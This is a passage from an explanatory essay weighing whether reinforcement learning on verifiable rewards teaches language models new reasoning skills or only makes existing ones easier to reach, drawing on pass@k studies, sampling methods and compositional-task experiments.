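One kind of training, distillation, did raise the whole curve. In distillation, a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every k tested, presumably because R1's text contained methods that the smaller model would almost never have produced.

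### Better sampling from the same weights

If training mostly makes a model's best answers more frequent, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A language model gives every possible answer a probability. They raised those probabilities to the fourth power, so an answer twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

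Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so their software approximates it. It generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. Then it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions and keeps one, with better odds for the more probable text. It repeats this ten times before adding the next block, and has no access to the correct answer at any point.

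| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one final answer | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, new sampling method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, the new sampling method closed 25.2 of the 28.9 points between the base model and the trained one. This result belongs in the top-right cell of the two-by-two table, with the old weights and a new elicitation. A tester who looked only at the first and last rows would have credited the training with all of the gain. A low temperature, an ordinary setting that makes the model favour probable tokens, closed 19.4 points without the new method.

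The sampling method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. It leads on HumanEval by six problems out of 164, and the reinforcement learning in the comparison was a modest run on the MATH training problems that was not meant to improve programming. Similar averages also don't prove that the two models solve the same problems. Still, this result shows more directly than any other in the dispute that a base model's ordinary score can be a poor guide to what its weights can do in a single answer.

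*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the same view with evidence from inside the models. It reports that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of different outputs but did not reshape the internal signals associated with arithmetic errors.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to measuring success by the final answer alone, because a base model given hundreds of attempts has many chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought was also correct.

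One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained from it. The base model caught up as usual with enough attempts when only final answers were scored. But when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 result is the better evidence because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and another contest set, where the base model already reasoned correctly within a few tries, and absent on Minerva.

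Wen and colleagues had too many chains to read by hand, so they had another model check each one several times and inspected some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. But that model has only 8 billion parameters, and it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may be biased toward chains written in the style of a reasoning model. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some chains themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that their smaller base model solved, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound chain. Six problems are too few to settle the matter, and the two teams studied models of different sizes.

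Wen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, rewarding only the final answer still favours good reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time, and a tenth of the model's chains of reasoning are correct, the average score is 27%. Correct chains score 63 points above that average and faulty ones 7 points below, so training makes correct chains more common. This explains why the method works, but it does little to settle whether training creates new abilities. A correct chain has to appear among the model's samples before training can reward it, which is what someone who believes in better access would expect.

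### New skills made from old ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that standard tests hide new skills because base models already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. To avoid this, they made up a task with 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One removes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying both to "planet" gives "tnlp".

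The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it could apply each function given only its name. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another, rewarding only correct final strings. The test used functions that had not appeared in this second stage. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the training problems had nested two at most. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised three-function accuracy above 2.6%. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't help with deeper nesting either.

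The pass@k results also differed from Yue's. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as k grew. With five functions, it widened from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, more attempts should have helped the starting model catch up.

Part of the gain may have come from unlearning a habit. Llama had just been fine-tuned on single functions, and more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether, so it may have learned to apply one function and stop. But the reinforcement learning also helped with Countdown, a different task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In a model that already knew the basic arithmetic skills, accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement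 learning on Countdown itself.

The result doesn't always hold in other experiments. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to chain three to five calculations only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them it learned nothing, even though it could do each calculation separately. This is probably because Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems, which their model sometimes solved, while *Select and Improve* started with longer ones. If a model never succeeds, there are no right answers for the training to reinforce. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that practising two mathematical skills separately seldom helped with problems that needed both.

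The cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a new ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything in its training data, whereas nobody outside the company that developed Qwen knows everything in Qwen's. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

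*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own samples, can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's distribution already contains. Even if this is true, training can still change what the model solves in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem needs five steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is 1%. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 80%, the model solves the five-step problem in 33% of single attempts. Training has added no step that the base model lacked, but the model now often solves a problem that the base model was unlikely to solve in any sensible number of attempts.

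### Practising what the model already knows

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) offered a different explanation for Yue's results. As Wen and colleagues describe it, ProRL suggested that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the models had time to explore. It reported new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k.

More training of the ordinary kind doesn't seem to be enough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

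Their explanation starts from the eight attempts that the model makes at each training problem. If even one is right, the success rate is probably near one in eight, so pass@256 is already almost 100%. Most of the training goes to problems of this kind. Further practice on them can't raise pass@256, and can only make the model produce its most common solutions more often and rarer ones, which it may need elsewhere, less often.

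Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing no right answer in 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of producing at least one in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. Their other experiment avoids this difficulty by training the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both tests.

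They turned this idea into a training method, but its results are more modest than the argument suggests. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. Still, the method shows that reinforcement learning does not have to lower pass@256, so Yue's pattern depends on how people train the model.

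The result also depends on where reinforcement learning starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the familiar pattern when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. But 32 attempts is a low limit for this test, since Yue's base models often needed more to catch up.

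Given these results, better access to an existing ability is the best explanation for most of the gain in small models trained on familiar kinds of mathematics. The results are also strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find solutions it would almost never have produced before, at least in artificial tasks where the training rewards combining skills. Outsiders can't measure how much each effect contributes in the largest commercial models.

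### Where elicitation ends and training begins

Researchers were already counting prompting and training together before reasoning models existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed five types of "post-training enhancements": tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times the original compute, and for some it was more than 20 times. The survey also included fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

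The grouping suited their question, which was how much better a finished model could become without an expensive new training run. Regulators need to know that, because many people besides the original developer can afford these techniques. But the grouping puts a new prompt in the same category as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, which changes the weights. Someone who reads that post-training enhancements improved a model fivefold can't tell whether the improvement required changing the weights.

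The amount of compute used therefore doesn't distinguish elicitation from training. Karan and Du's sampling is elicitation even though it multiplies the compute needed for each answer, and an afternoon of fine-tuning that uses little compute is still training. We can use the distinction to decide which checkpoint to credit for a result, but not to decide whether the trained checkpoint's ability was new. For that, somebody has to sample the base model on the same problems and state the number of attempts and the checker used.

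When training only improves access to an existing ability, a successor's success is evidence of what the earlier weights could do. Yue's base model could solve all 19 of the AIME problems that the trained model solved, so assuming this from the trained model's success would have been right every time. The same assumption about Yuan's five-function problems would often have been wrong, even with 1,024 attempts allowed. Misattributed success is a bad inference, but its conclusion is sometimes true, most often when the successor was trained by reinforcement learning from a known base model.

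The choice of earlier model also matters. People usually compare a reasoning model with the chatbot that came before it, but that chatbot has had training of its own, so it may not be the model the developer started from. Even for the chatbot, one attempt per problem doesn't show how many problems it could solve with more attempts. GPT-4o, for example, solved none of Kambhampati's 600 disguised planning problems. If its true success rate had been 0.5% on every problem, it would still have scored zero about one time in 20, and its pass@256 would have been 72%. A program can check a plan quickly, so many attempts would have been easy to mark.
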